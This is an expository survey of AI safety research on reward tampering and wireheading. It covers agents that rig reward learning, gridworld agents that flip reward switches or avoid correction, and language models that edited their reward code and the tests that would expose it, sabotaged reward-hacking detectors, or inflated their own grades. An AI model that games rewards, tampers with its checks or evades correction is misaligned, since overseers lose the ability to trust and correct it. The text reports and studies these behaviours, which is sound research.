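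Experiments on lasting change appear to disagree. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube, in which more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect in the short term. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, far less than years of daily use. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), acknowledges practical limits on the effect sizes that academic experiments can detect.

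A longer experiment did find a change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The sample was 4,965 people, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction, but the researchers detected no effect on partisanship.

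Nature Asia, summarising the paper, reports that people on the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activist accounts, and that going back to a chronological feed had little effect on whom they followed. This may explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects, because the algorithm may already have influenced users by then.

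For auto-induced shift, the change in whom people follow matters more than the change in opinion. The accounts a person follows help determine what a later feed can show, so the algorithm had changed its own future inputs, and the change remained after the algorithm was turned off. The experiment therefore supports one assumption of the simulation, on one platform in one country. It doesn't test whether X's training process favoured models because they changed users, or whether the changed users were easier to predict. A direct test would use the same platform and performance measure to compare a training method that selects among models in use with one that doesn't.

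It is hard to tell from records of ordinary operation whether a model's own predictions caused its data to drift, because data also drift for outside reasons such as elections. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) presents what it describes as the first detector designed to distinguish the two kinds of drift. The detector worked on three datasets, but the researchers had added the prediction-driven drift themselves.

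## An agent that learns its reward function while acting on it

The recommender on the simulated news site changed its readers, but the measure of its accuracy stayed the same. If a system also learns the measure from people, it can change the measure by changing the people. Engineers usually learn a reward function from people first, as in RLHF, and then train an agent to maximise it. If an agent does both at once, any action that affects people's answers also affects its reward, which gives it a shortcut to raising that reward.

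*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studied agents that manipulate the process that gives them their values. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) described the problem in general mathematical terms.

### How a history selects a reward function

The agent takes actions and receives observations in turn until it has a complete history, h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ. A reward function R assigns a number to every complete history, and the agent starts with several candidates for R. A reward-learning process is any rule that gives the probability of each candidate after each history, P(R | h). The value of a policy π is then

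V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h).

In this formula, the history determines both R(h), how well the agent did by a given standard, and P(R | h), the chance that this standard applies. The agent can therefore raise V by doing well or by making it more likely that an easy standard applies. Armstrong's earlier post *Reward function learning the learning process* describes a robot that can cook or wash, with levers that set which task counts. Its best plan is to cook two pizzas and then push the lever for cooking, which serves only to make the earlier cooking count.

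### Choosing which parent to ask

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child is deciding between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, and the answer settles which reward function applies. Success comes more easily in banking, so the banker's reward function pays 10 and the doctor's pays 1. Asking a parent sounds like ordinary learning, but whether it is depends on what the child already believes about the answers:

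| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

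In the last case, the child chooses a career by deciding which parent to ask. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1.

The child can rig the learning process even when it is unsure what each parent will say. Suppose there is a 30% chance that both parents say "banker", a 30% chance that both say "doctor", a 30% chance that only the mother says "banker" and a 10% chance that only the father does. The mother then says "banker" 60% of the time and the father 40%, so asking her gives an expected reward of 6.4 and asking him gives 4.6. The child asks the mother, although nothing in the example makes her advice better.

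For the general definition, let R̄(h) be the average of the candidates after history h, weighted by their probabilities:

R̄(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) R.

A process is unriggable if the expected average, Σₕ P(h | π) R̄(h), is the same for every policy π, starting from any point in the history. Otherwise it is riggable. In an unriggable process, the agent may expect to become more certain, but it can't push the expected result in a direction it prefers. The process in the career example is unriggable exactly when the two ways for the parents to disagree are equally likely.

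*Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the paper, includes a case where the fault is harder to spot. One of two guards always lies and the other always tells the truth. An AI must find out whether people prefer cake or death. Its rule is to identify the truthful guard with 99% confidence and then accept that guard's answer. If it is 98% sure that the red guard is truthful, expects him to say "cake", and would find death easier to deliver, it does best to stop investigating.

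Uninfluenceability is a stronger condition. It requires some set of probabilities P(R | E), where E is the environment, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_E P(R | E) P(E | h).

The environment determines the reward function, or at least the probability of each possible reward function, and the agent's actions can only reveal which environment it is in. If the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the environment, and the agent can learn it by asking either of them.

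If all four combinations are possible, no such fact exists. In one of the possible environments, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother hears "banker" and becomes certain of banking, so banking must be right in every environment that is still possible, including this one. A child who asks the father hears "doctor" and becomes certain of medicine, so medicine must be right in the same environment, which contradicts the first conclusion.

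Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong explains in *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* that an unriggable process that can be influenced may become riggable when the agent learns something new. Suppose the child in the second row of the table finds the mother's diary and learns that she favours banking. Asking her now gives "banker" for certain, while the father's answer is still a coin toss, so the child can rig the outcome by choosing whom to ask. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary would have told the child what both of them would say, and the choice of parent would make no difference.

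### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent that can't change the odds of getting each reward function can still gain by swapping them. In Armstrong and colleagues' chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. If it does, then on heads it plays white and earns 1 if black wins, so it can earn the reward by losing on purpose.

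With or without the swap, the agent has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward function for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game deliberately is much easier than winning one. Ignoring draws, an agent that normally wins 60% of its games expects a reward of 0.6 without the swap and nearly 1 with it.

The swap changes which goal is paired with which situation. Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, gives the example of a student who influences her teacher to set early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects, while the overall mix of deadlines stays the same.

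Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, perhaps over a larger set of environments, that matches it in the probability of every observation and in R̄(h) after every history. Armstrong illustrates this with a ghost that has already decided on the child's career. Once the child picks a parent, the ghost takes over that parent and gives its own answer. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the child sees the same answers with the same probabilities as in the second row of the table, but is now discovering a decision the ghost had already made.

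Because R̄(h) is the same in both processes, every policy has the same value in both, and the best policy is the same. The theorem is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, since the chess process also has an uninfluenceable equivalent, and an agent trained on that equivalent would still swap its goals and throw the game. Similarly, Shah thought the student's deadlines would probably satisfy the stronger condition too, depending on the formalisation.

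### Accepting a sure loss

A riggable process can lead the agent to choose something that is worse by every candidate standard. Take the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and charge one point for asking the mother:

| | Under the banker's reward function | Under the doctor's reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

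Asking the father gives one point more than asking the mother in both columns. But asking the mother selects the first column, and asking the father selects the second. The child therefore compares 9 points for the mother with 1 for the father, and asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

Under an unriggable process, the best policy provably never chooses an option when another is certain to earn more reward under every candidate reward function. The agent's actions cannot change the expected average of the candidates, so an option that is certain to earn more under every candidate also earns more under the average.

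Any riggable process, on the other hand, leads to a sure loss for some choice of rewards, though it may do no harm with others. The proof keeps the learning process fixed and changes the rewards that the candidate functions assign. In the career example, this produces a banker's function that gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and a doctor's function that gives −1 and 0. The child compares 1 with 0 and asks the mother, again losing a point under both functions.

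### What the mother would have said

Armstrong and colleagues' solution is to make the reward function depend on events that the agent can't change. They compare three instructions about an envelope. If the agent must maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence what that reward is. If it must maximise the reward that the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. If it must maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write in the envelope but gains nothing from it.

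In general, the designers pick a default policy π₀ and use the reward function that the original process would have selected if the agent had followed it:

P(R | E) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, E) P(R | h).

If the default is to ask the mother, the correct career is the one she would have named. The child may still ask the father, but his answer matters only as evidence of what she would have said. In the chess example, if the default is not to swap, the agent gains nothing by swapping, because the reward depends on what the coin would have selected without the swap.

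To test this, Armstrong and colleagues built a four-by-three grid. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. A pile of money lies just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The money gives a reward of 10 under the banker's function, and the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor's. Until the agent asks a parent, the process gives each function a probability of one half.

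The researchers trained a standard agent and a counterfactual one by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each set-up. The default policy went straight to the mother, so they treated her answer as correct. The table gives the scores of the best policies that the agents learned:

| What the agent believes | Standard agent, by its own learned reward | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
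|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both agents collect the money. The standard agent first walks to the mother for an answer it could have predicted, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. This detour lowers its reward by 0.4 whichever function is right.

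In the second row, the standard agent never asks a parent, because either one would say "doctor" and leave it with at most 0.7 points after the walk. If it stays uncertain, it can take the money and count half of the 10 points. In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is closer, and when the parents disagree it pursues the wrong career.

The standard agents behaved as the theory predicts, but the researchers had specified exactly how each answer changed the reward function. The experiment shows that the incentives exist in a small world, but it gives little evidence of how often a realistic system would find them.

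The repair also depends heavily on the default. Armstrong warns in an earlier post that "ask an infant who answers at random" is uninfluenceable, and so is "learn what the adult wants and do the opposite". A reward function that never changes is also uninfluenceable. An agent permanently rewarded for each thumbs-up can't influence its reward function, but it still gains by pressuring people to give a thumbs-up.

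Armstrong and colleagues add that designers would have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely. They also expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable, so designers who want the guarantee must settle much more in advance. The earlier post suggests that a little rigging may be acceptable in exchange for other benefits.

An older remedy restricts the agent's actions. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe a chess program that is unsure what its users want. It assigns a two-thirds probability to a utility function in which losing is worth −1, and one-third to a function in which losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 in both. If the program loses and jams its reward sensor at +1, all its evidence supports the second function, and it expects a value of 1.

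Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take an action only if it expects the resulting evidence, on average, to leave its beliefs unchanged. Under this rule, losing has an expected value of ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the program prefers the neutral position. Designers don't have to list the forbidden actions, but the proof covers only one action followed by one reward.

### Learners that only follow the slope

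Armstrong and colleagues' formal results assume an agent that knows how its actions affect its reward function and picks the best policy overall. A neural network trained by gradient steps may lack this knowledge, but it can still learn to rig the reward-learning process if its training score uses the reward function that its actions selected.

In the sure-loss example, if the child asks the mother with probability p, the expected score is 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p, which rises by 8 as p goes from 0 to 1. If the engineers instead hold the reward function fixed during each update, the score is 10 − p under the banker's function and 1 − p under the doctor's, so the slope is −1 in both cases. The payoffs are the same, but the first training signal pushes the child towards the mother and the second pushes the child away. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the first signal reveals the incentive and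 the second hides it. An outer loop that kept the agents with the highest final scores could reveal it again.

The agents on the grid learned by trial and error, without a model of how their reward function worked. They could do this because the researchers included each agent's current reward function in its state, and because the payoffs that differed between careers came only at the end, after any answer.

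Armstrong's earlier post explains why Q-learning would fail on the pizza problem. Q-learning credits each pizza according to what the robot believes at that moment, before it reaches the lever. To discover the trick, a learner has to score the whole episode by the final reward function.

A gradient learner also has to try the manipulation before training can reinforce it. If p comes from a softmax over two scores, the slope with respect to the mother's score is 8p(1 − p), which is 2 when p is one half but only about 0.008 when p is one in a thousand. An agent that could work out the consequences would ask the mother at once. *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the related argument that, in reinforcement learning in general, theorems of convergence to the best policy hold only under certain conditions, so a trained system need not end up pursuing its reward.

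Shah attributes the fault to engineers training the agent but not the rule that updates its beliefs about the reward. The agent then learns to manipulate the rule. Suppose Alice prefers apples to bananas, and a robot infers that she likes whatever she eats. Apples are easier for the robot to grip, so it throws the bananas away, watches her eat an apple, and concludes that she likes apples. The conclusion is true, but the robot would have reached it whatever she preferred. Shah wrote that most reward-learning methods of the time could fail like this with a powerful enough optimiser.

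He suggests assistance games, which judge a policy by Alice's actual preferences, averaged over the robot's initial beliefs about them. The robot then gains nothing by throwing the bananas away, and offering her both fruits is useful because it can learn from her choice. The method still fails if the robot's initial beliefs or its assumptions about her behaviour are wrong.

### People whose answers can move

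Giving an agent a small new ability can make its learning process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward by granting access to users who type the right password. If the bot can also message users to ask for the password, its best policy is to tell everyone the password and let them in.

People's answers also depend on how a question is worded. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers reworded their questions so that people's preferences would better fit the model used to learn from them. One rewording made the learned reward function produce near-optimal behaviour more often, while another gave no consistent benefit. The researchers did this to improve learning, but an agent that chooses its own questions could also influence the answers through its wording.

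The counterfactual repair assumes that some default answer can serve as the correct one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption and lets the person's reward function change in response to the AI. An event can then be good by the person's earlier preferences but bad by the later ones. The paper argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence in such settings.

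An agent can exploit a learned reward function without influencing how it is learned. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses agents that played Atari games for learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, and the learned function also rewarded being near the key. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Recent work on online preference learning touches on these problems but does not test for rigging. *PREFER* (2026) adapts summaries of reviews to a user's preferences while the user gives feedback. The researchers used independent sources of feedback to check that the gains did not come only from the system's own model of preferences. In one 100-round test with a fixed simulated preference, adaptation raised utility by 0.00314 over a version that did not adapt. The gain was small but consistent across the tests. Because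 the preference was fixed, this test could not have shown the system changing what its user wanted.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent like the one that never asked its parents. This agent could ask for clarification before acting but received no feedback afterwards. When users' preferences changed, it rarely asked, although its outdated beliefs made it systematically wrong. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it avoided questions to protect its reward. Versions that also received feedback after acting adapted quickly.

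## An agent that can change its own reward function

The child in the career example could influence its reward function only by choosing whom to ask. An agent with access to the program that computes its reward can change that program directly. Everitt and colleagues study this in a gridworld where the settings of the reward function are objects on the floor.

### Rocks, diamonds and two switches

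The grid contains two rocks, one diamond and a goal area. The agent pushes the objects by walking into them, and on every step it receives

R = w₁ × (diamonds in the goal area) + w₂ × (rocks in the goal area).

Each weight has its own tile, and stepping on that tile switches the weight between −1 and +1. A user stands on another tile. The designers want diamonds, so a visit to the user sets the weights to w₁ = +1 and w₂ = −1. At the start, the weights are the wrong way round, at w₁ = −1 and w₂ = +1. The designers hope that the agent will pass the user, receive the correction and fetch the diamond. Once the objects are in place, three plans give these rewards:

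| Plan | w₁, w₂ | In the goal area | Observed reward per step | Reward per step by the intended weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user | +1, −1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and the switches | −1, +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the user and flip w₁ | +1, +1 | All three objects | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward flips the switch, provided the episode is long enough for the extra reward to outweigh the walk. Correction doesn't prevent this, because the agent can flip w₂ after visiting the user and reach the same two weights.

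Adding a tampering penalty to the reward function would not reliably help either. Everitt and colleagues point out that the penalty no longer applies once another function has replaced the original.

Mathematically, a switch is a tile like any other, and the agent is following its best plan. The behaviour counts as tampering only because the designers regard those two tiles as the reward function and assumed that the agent would neither touch them nor walk around the user. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering by such conditions, which designers must state for each system.

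### Judging the future by today's reward function

The standard agent scores each future state with the weights that will apply at that time. The proposed repair is to score every future state with the weights that apply now. If Θₖ stands for the weights at the present step k, the agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …,

where each S is a predicted state. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation, with RF short for reward function, and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe it as a method for agents that can simulate the results of different policies. It is easiest to build when the agent knows its reward function.

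Under the starting weights, two rocks in the goal area score 2, and adding the diamond lowers the score to 1. Flipping w₁ no longer makes the diamond attractive, because the agent still evaluates the result with w₁ = −1.

The agent repeats this calculation at every step, using the current weights. If the weights change, its plan changes too, so it may push rocks into the goal area and later try to remove them. Designers can handle this inconsistency in two ways, which lead the agent to respond to correction in opposite ways.

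One agent plans for later changes to its reward function. It predicts that after visiting the user it would fetch the diamond, worth −1 under its current weights, and leave the rocks, worth 2. It therefore gathers rocks while avoiding both the user and the switches, which protects its reward function from correction as well as from accidents.

The other agent plans as if its current weights would guide all its future choices, so it predicts the same score whether or not it visits the user or flips a switch. It heads for the rocks, passes the user on the way, receives the correct weights and gathers the diamond.

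This success depends partly on where the user stands, because the second agent has no reason to either avoid correction or seek it. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would deliver the rocks.

Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The agent that ignores changes is also simpler to program, because it doesn't have to predict its later weights. Some common algorithms may already behave in one of these ways. SARSA may plan for changes, because it learns from the action it actually takes next. Q-learning may ignore changes, because it assumes it will take the best action by its current estimates.

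The guarantees rest on assumptions that designers could easily miss:

- Changing the reward function must not directly affect anything else in the world. Otherwise, an agent might rewrite its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.
- The reward must depend only on the state being scored, and not on what the weights are at that time.
- For the agent that plans ahead, the weights must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, it might change them to learn something from the user's reaction.

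If all three conditions hold, the only reason the agent that plans ahead can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. For the agent that ignores changes, the first two conditions are enough to ensure that it has no reason to influence the function.

### Fake diamonds

An accurate reward function still produces the wrong reward if the agent feeds it false information. In a second gridworld, the agent and the reward function receive a view of only four tiles at a time. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view by stepping on certain tiles, as if it had taped small photographs to its camera. It earns the most by covering the whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. Judging the future by the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because the agent hasn't changed the function.

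Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, generalized this problem with the delusion box, which lets an agent control its own inputs. The box undermined the agents that sought reward, a goal or correct predictions, but not the one that sought knowledge.

As a remedy, Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. In the gridworld, the agent sees the real positions of the diamonds before it adds any fakes. Because it can remove the fakes later, it needs to remember those positions to predict what it will see. A reward based on its beliefs about the real diamonds would not count the fakes.

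If the reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input, it has to interpret them correctly, and their format can change during training. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a pair of numbers, (0.9, 0.1), that means 90% confidence in a state under one predictive model and 10% confidence in the same state under another. Changing the model would reverse what the agent gets rewarded for, even though nothing in the world had changed.

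### Agents that can rewrite themselves

The gridworld agent has only two switches. Earlier theorists gave agents complete control over their own code and asked which changes the agents would choose. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, considered agents whose actions can replace the program that picks their later actions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, used a similar model and also let the agent replace its utility function, which scores each step between 0 and 1.

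One example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a command instead of a move and set its utility to 1, whatever happens on the board. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the change.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and good play earns an average utility of 0.5 per step, which is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in total. After the change, the program would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 per step by the original standard. Three kinds of agent would compare the options as follows:

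| Agent | Which utility function scores the future? | Which policy does it expect to follow? | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The later one | Either | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The current one | The later one | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function because a constant score of 1 gives the highest total. The ignorant agent sees no difference and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent counts 0.5 for the present move and 0.9 for all the careless ones after it, so it leaves its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues say that Orseau and Ring had already discussed value functions equivalent to the realistic ones.

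The ignorant agent makes the same calculation as the gridworld agent that accepted correction. Its indifference is harmful when it might break itself but useful when people want to repair it.

For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues (2016) prove that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent switches to will also act optimally by the original utility function. If a new policy would act badly after some possible observation, switching to it would lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability. An optimal agent would therefore not switch. Hibbard had proved a weaker result, that an agent which changes itself only for a strict gain keeps its utility function and discount factor. The 2016 proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

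The proof assumes that the agent knows what every self-modification would do, and that its beliefs about the world and its utility don't depend on which modifications it has made. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to.

The guarantee also doesn't make the original utility function a good one. If that function is wrong, the realistic agent will resist correction. It may even modify itself to stop learning what people value, or to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

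### Small mistakes can grow

Real programs are not perfect optimisers. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, replaced the perfect agent with one whose choices may fall short of the best expected value by up to ε. They proved that by step t, self-modification may have cost the agent up to

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

of the value still available from then on. The second term is the most that any agent can lose.

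The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so a change that does great damage later can look like a tiny mistake now. With ε = 0.01, the possible loss reaches its maximum of 10 after about 66 steps if γ = 0.9, and its maximum of 100 after about 916 steps if γ = 0.99.

Errors in knowledge don't grow in this way. If a perfect optimiser's utility function is wrong by at most ε per step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in the first example, however long it runs. It continues to protect its nearly correct goal, whereas an agent that has a correct goal but makes slightly careless choices can lose the goal altogether.

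These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that typical agents would decline so far. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent. But their result means that the 2016 theorem doesn't extend to agents that are only close to optimal.

### Why a gradient step offers no such protection

Everitt and colleagues' 2016 framework doesn't count ordinary learning as self-modification. A Q-learning program's behaviour changes as its history grows, but it always uses the same fixed rule to choose an action from that whole history. A program that adjusts its reward weights by gradient steps also follows a fixed rule, but that rule includes none of the comparisons that protect the realistic agent.

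Suppose engineers let the gridworld program adjust w₁ and w₂ in this way to raise its observed reward. The slope for each weight is the number of objects of that kind in the goal area. With both rocks there, the slope is 2 for w₂ and 0 for w₁. A step of size 0.1 raises w₂ from 1 to 1.2 and the reward from 2 to 2.4. The state is still worth 2 by the old weights, but the program doesn't calculate this or predict what it will do under the new weights.

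The realistic agent is safe because it predicts the consequences of a change, scores them by its current standard and picks the best option. The gradient step does none of this and is most like the hedonistic agent, because it moves towards weights under which the present state scores higher.

Using the old weights to judge the change would have stopped the two-weight chatbot's first step, because the new weights rewarded a change of style that scored worse under the old ones. The meta-gradient with a fixed outer objective already includes part of this check.

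### Modification-Considering Value Learning

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built the check into ordinary deep reinforcement learning. Their method, MCVL, treats each new experience as a possible change to the learner. An experience consists of a situation, an action, the reward received and the next situation.

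The learner first trains on experiences that contain no reward hacking. From these, it learns a critic and a reward model, which here predicts the reward for each action. It then repeats four steps:

1. The learner acts and compares the reward it receives with the reward model's prediction. If the two are close, it stores the experience and learns as usual.
2. If they differ, it makes two copies of itself and trains them for the same number of updates. Only one copy sees the new experience.
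3. It simulates both copies' policies and scores them with its current reward model, using the critic for rewards beyond the end of the simulation. It doesn't update either model while scoring.
4. If the copy that saw the experience scores at least as well as the other, the learner keeps the experience. Otherwise, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

Opryshko and colleagues tested a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The learner first trains in a grid without the switch, where its reward model learns that rocks are bad. When the learner later gets +10 for a rock, the copy that trains on this experience starts to favour rocks. The reward model still scores rocks as bad, so that copy loses the comparison and the learner discards the experience.

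The other gridworlds offer different ways to cheat: a cell that gives a false bonus, a forbidden shortcut that carries no penalty while the supervisor is away, and a bucket that makes every tomato plant look watered. Three simulated robots can also earn false rewards. One of them, a robot arm, gets 50 points for staying in a small hidden region for 15 frames.

Over ten runs per task, the ordinary learners hacked the reward. In all seven tasks, MCVL's final true performance was comparable to that of a learner trained on the true reward.

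A simpler method did nearly as well. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the first stage of training and dropped the comparison of copies, and the learner still matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks.

The frozen model failed on the absent supervisor task, where nine of ten runs ended below the worst run with the true reward. It also failed on the tomato task, but there MCVL had a simulator that showed which plants were really wet, and the frozen model did not use one. Only the absent supervisor task therefore gives clear evidence for comparing copies.

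The length of the forecast also matters. The copies trained for 500 to 7,500 updates in the gridworlds and 10,000 on the robots. A variant that compared the policy before and after a single gradient step did not reliably prevent hacking. One step hardly changes the policy, and by the time the policy does change, the critic and the reward model have already learned to score the new behaviour highly. Checking each small step against the old standard may therefore do little good if that standard changes along with the policy.

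Opryshko and colleagues also examined the more common remedy of penalising distance from a safe policy. In rocks and diamonds, they looked for a penalty weight that would rank the intended behaviour above both hacking and the unimproved safe policy. No such weight existed in any of the ten runs, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the improvement.

### Where the check can fail

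MCVL guarantees that if the learner's estimate of each copy's return is within ε of the true value, keeping an experience lowers the copy's true return by at most 2ε. The bound applies to one decision at a time, so many small losses could still add up.

MCVL gets its standard from the first stage of training, and without that stage it did no better than the ordinary learner. In the simplest gridworld, 300 steps of this training were enough for every run. But if the standard is wrong from the start, it stays wrong. Opryshko and colleagues mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a program learned to collect boosts over and over instead of finishing the course. If the reward model has learned that boosts are good, MCVL will allow this behaviour.

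The threshold in the first step could also miss false rewards that grow slowly. The learner checks an experience only if the reward differs enough from the prediction, and the reward model continues to learn from every experience the learner keeps. A false reward that grew slowly enough could stay below the threshold and gradually shift the predictions used to check later rewards. The experiments all used abrupt false rewards, so they don't test for this kind of proxy drift.

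Detection also became less consistent when the number of supervisors on screen rose from one to ten, although this changed only the picture. The copies also need an environment to practise in. Most tests used the environment's true rules for the simulations, and only the box-moving task also worked with a learned model. In rocks and diamonds, the learner had to compare policies from the start of the episode, because once a rock was in the goal area neither copy could get it out. On the robots, the checks made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

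### Language models that edited their reward code

The gridworld learners find a switch by stepping on it, but a language model that can read the code for its reward could work out what an edit would do before trying it. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained models on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, from flattering the user to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The final task, which was not part of the training, gave the models access to a copy of the code that computed their reward.

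The models edited the reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those cases, they also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model without the earlier training made no such edits in 100,000 trials. Training the models to stop gaming the easier tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. The researchers had designed the tasks to be easy to game, so the rates are a poor guide to how often models in ordinary use would do this. But the results suggest that rewarding small exploits can make a model more likely to attempt a larger one.

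MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues used a setup closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks Anthropic had used to train its real models. The model learned to cheat, for example by making the test program exit early and report success. When the researchers later asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code in 12% of trials.

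This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.14%, because the researchers measured a different behaviour in a model they had already taught about cheating. They also found that when they told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

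## Language models trained on their own grades

A language model can raise its reward without editing any reward code if its own output is the reward. Suppose a model summarises an article and then grades the summary between 0 and 1, and the training program uses that grade as the reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, proved how much such a model can gain by inflating its grades, then trained two models this way.

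The behaviour parameters θ now produce both the answers and the grades, so any update that changes how the model answers can also change how it grades.

### Why full marks always win

The proof concerns rewards between 0 and 1 and makes three assumptions:

1. One action always earns the full reward of 1.
2. Honest work earns at most r on average, where r is below 1.
3. The first action is available in every situation.

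A model that always takes the first action earns 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy can earn. A model that works honestly for one step earns at most r on that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. Since 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ/(1 − γ), always taking the first action earns at least 1 − r more. If honest summaries earn 0.2, full marks earn at least 0.8 more, whatever the discount factor.

A model that grades itself gets the most reward by writing a grade of 1, and that reward is the same whether its summary is careful or nonsense. The proof therefore implies only that the best policy's reward no longer depends on how well it does the task. It doesn't imply that the model will abandon the task.

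### Five hundred rounds of self-grading

Africa and Ting used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two open models with about 8 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. An external program scored the answers. For summaries it used ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary. The experiment had three conditions:

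- **External reward:** the model answers, and the external score is the reward.
- **Ignored grade:** the model also grades its answer, but the external score is still the reward.
- **Self-grade as reward:** the model's grade is the reward.

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. Training used REINFORCE, with each reward compared to a running average of recent ones.

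When Llama was trained on summarisation with its own grades as the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score was about 0.05. With external reward, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average external score, reached about 0.92 on this task. It was already about 0.55 when the program didn't use the grades, so much of the gap was ordinary overconfidence.

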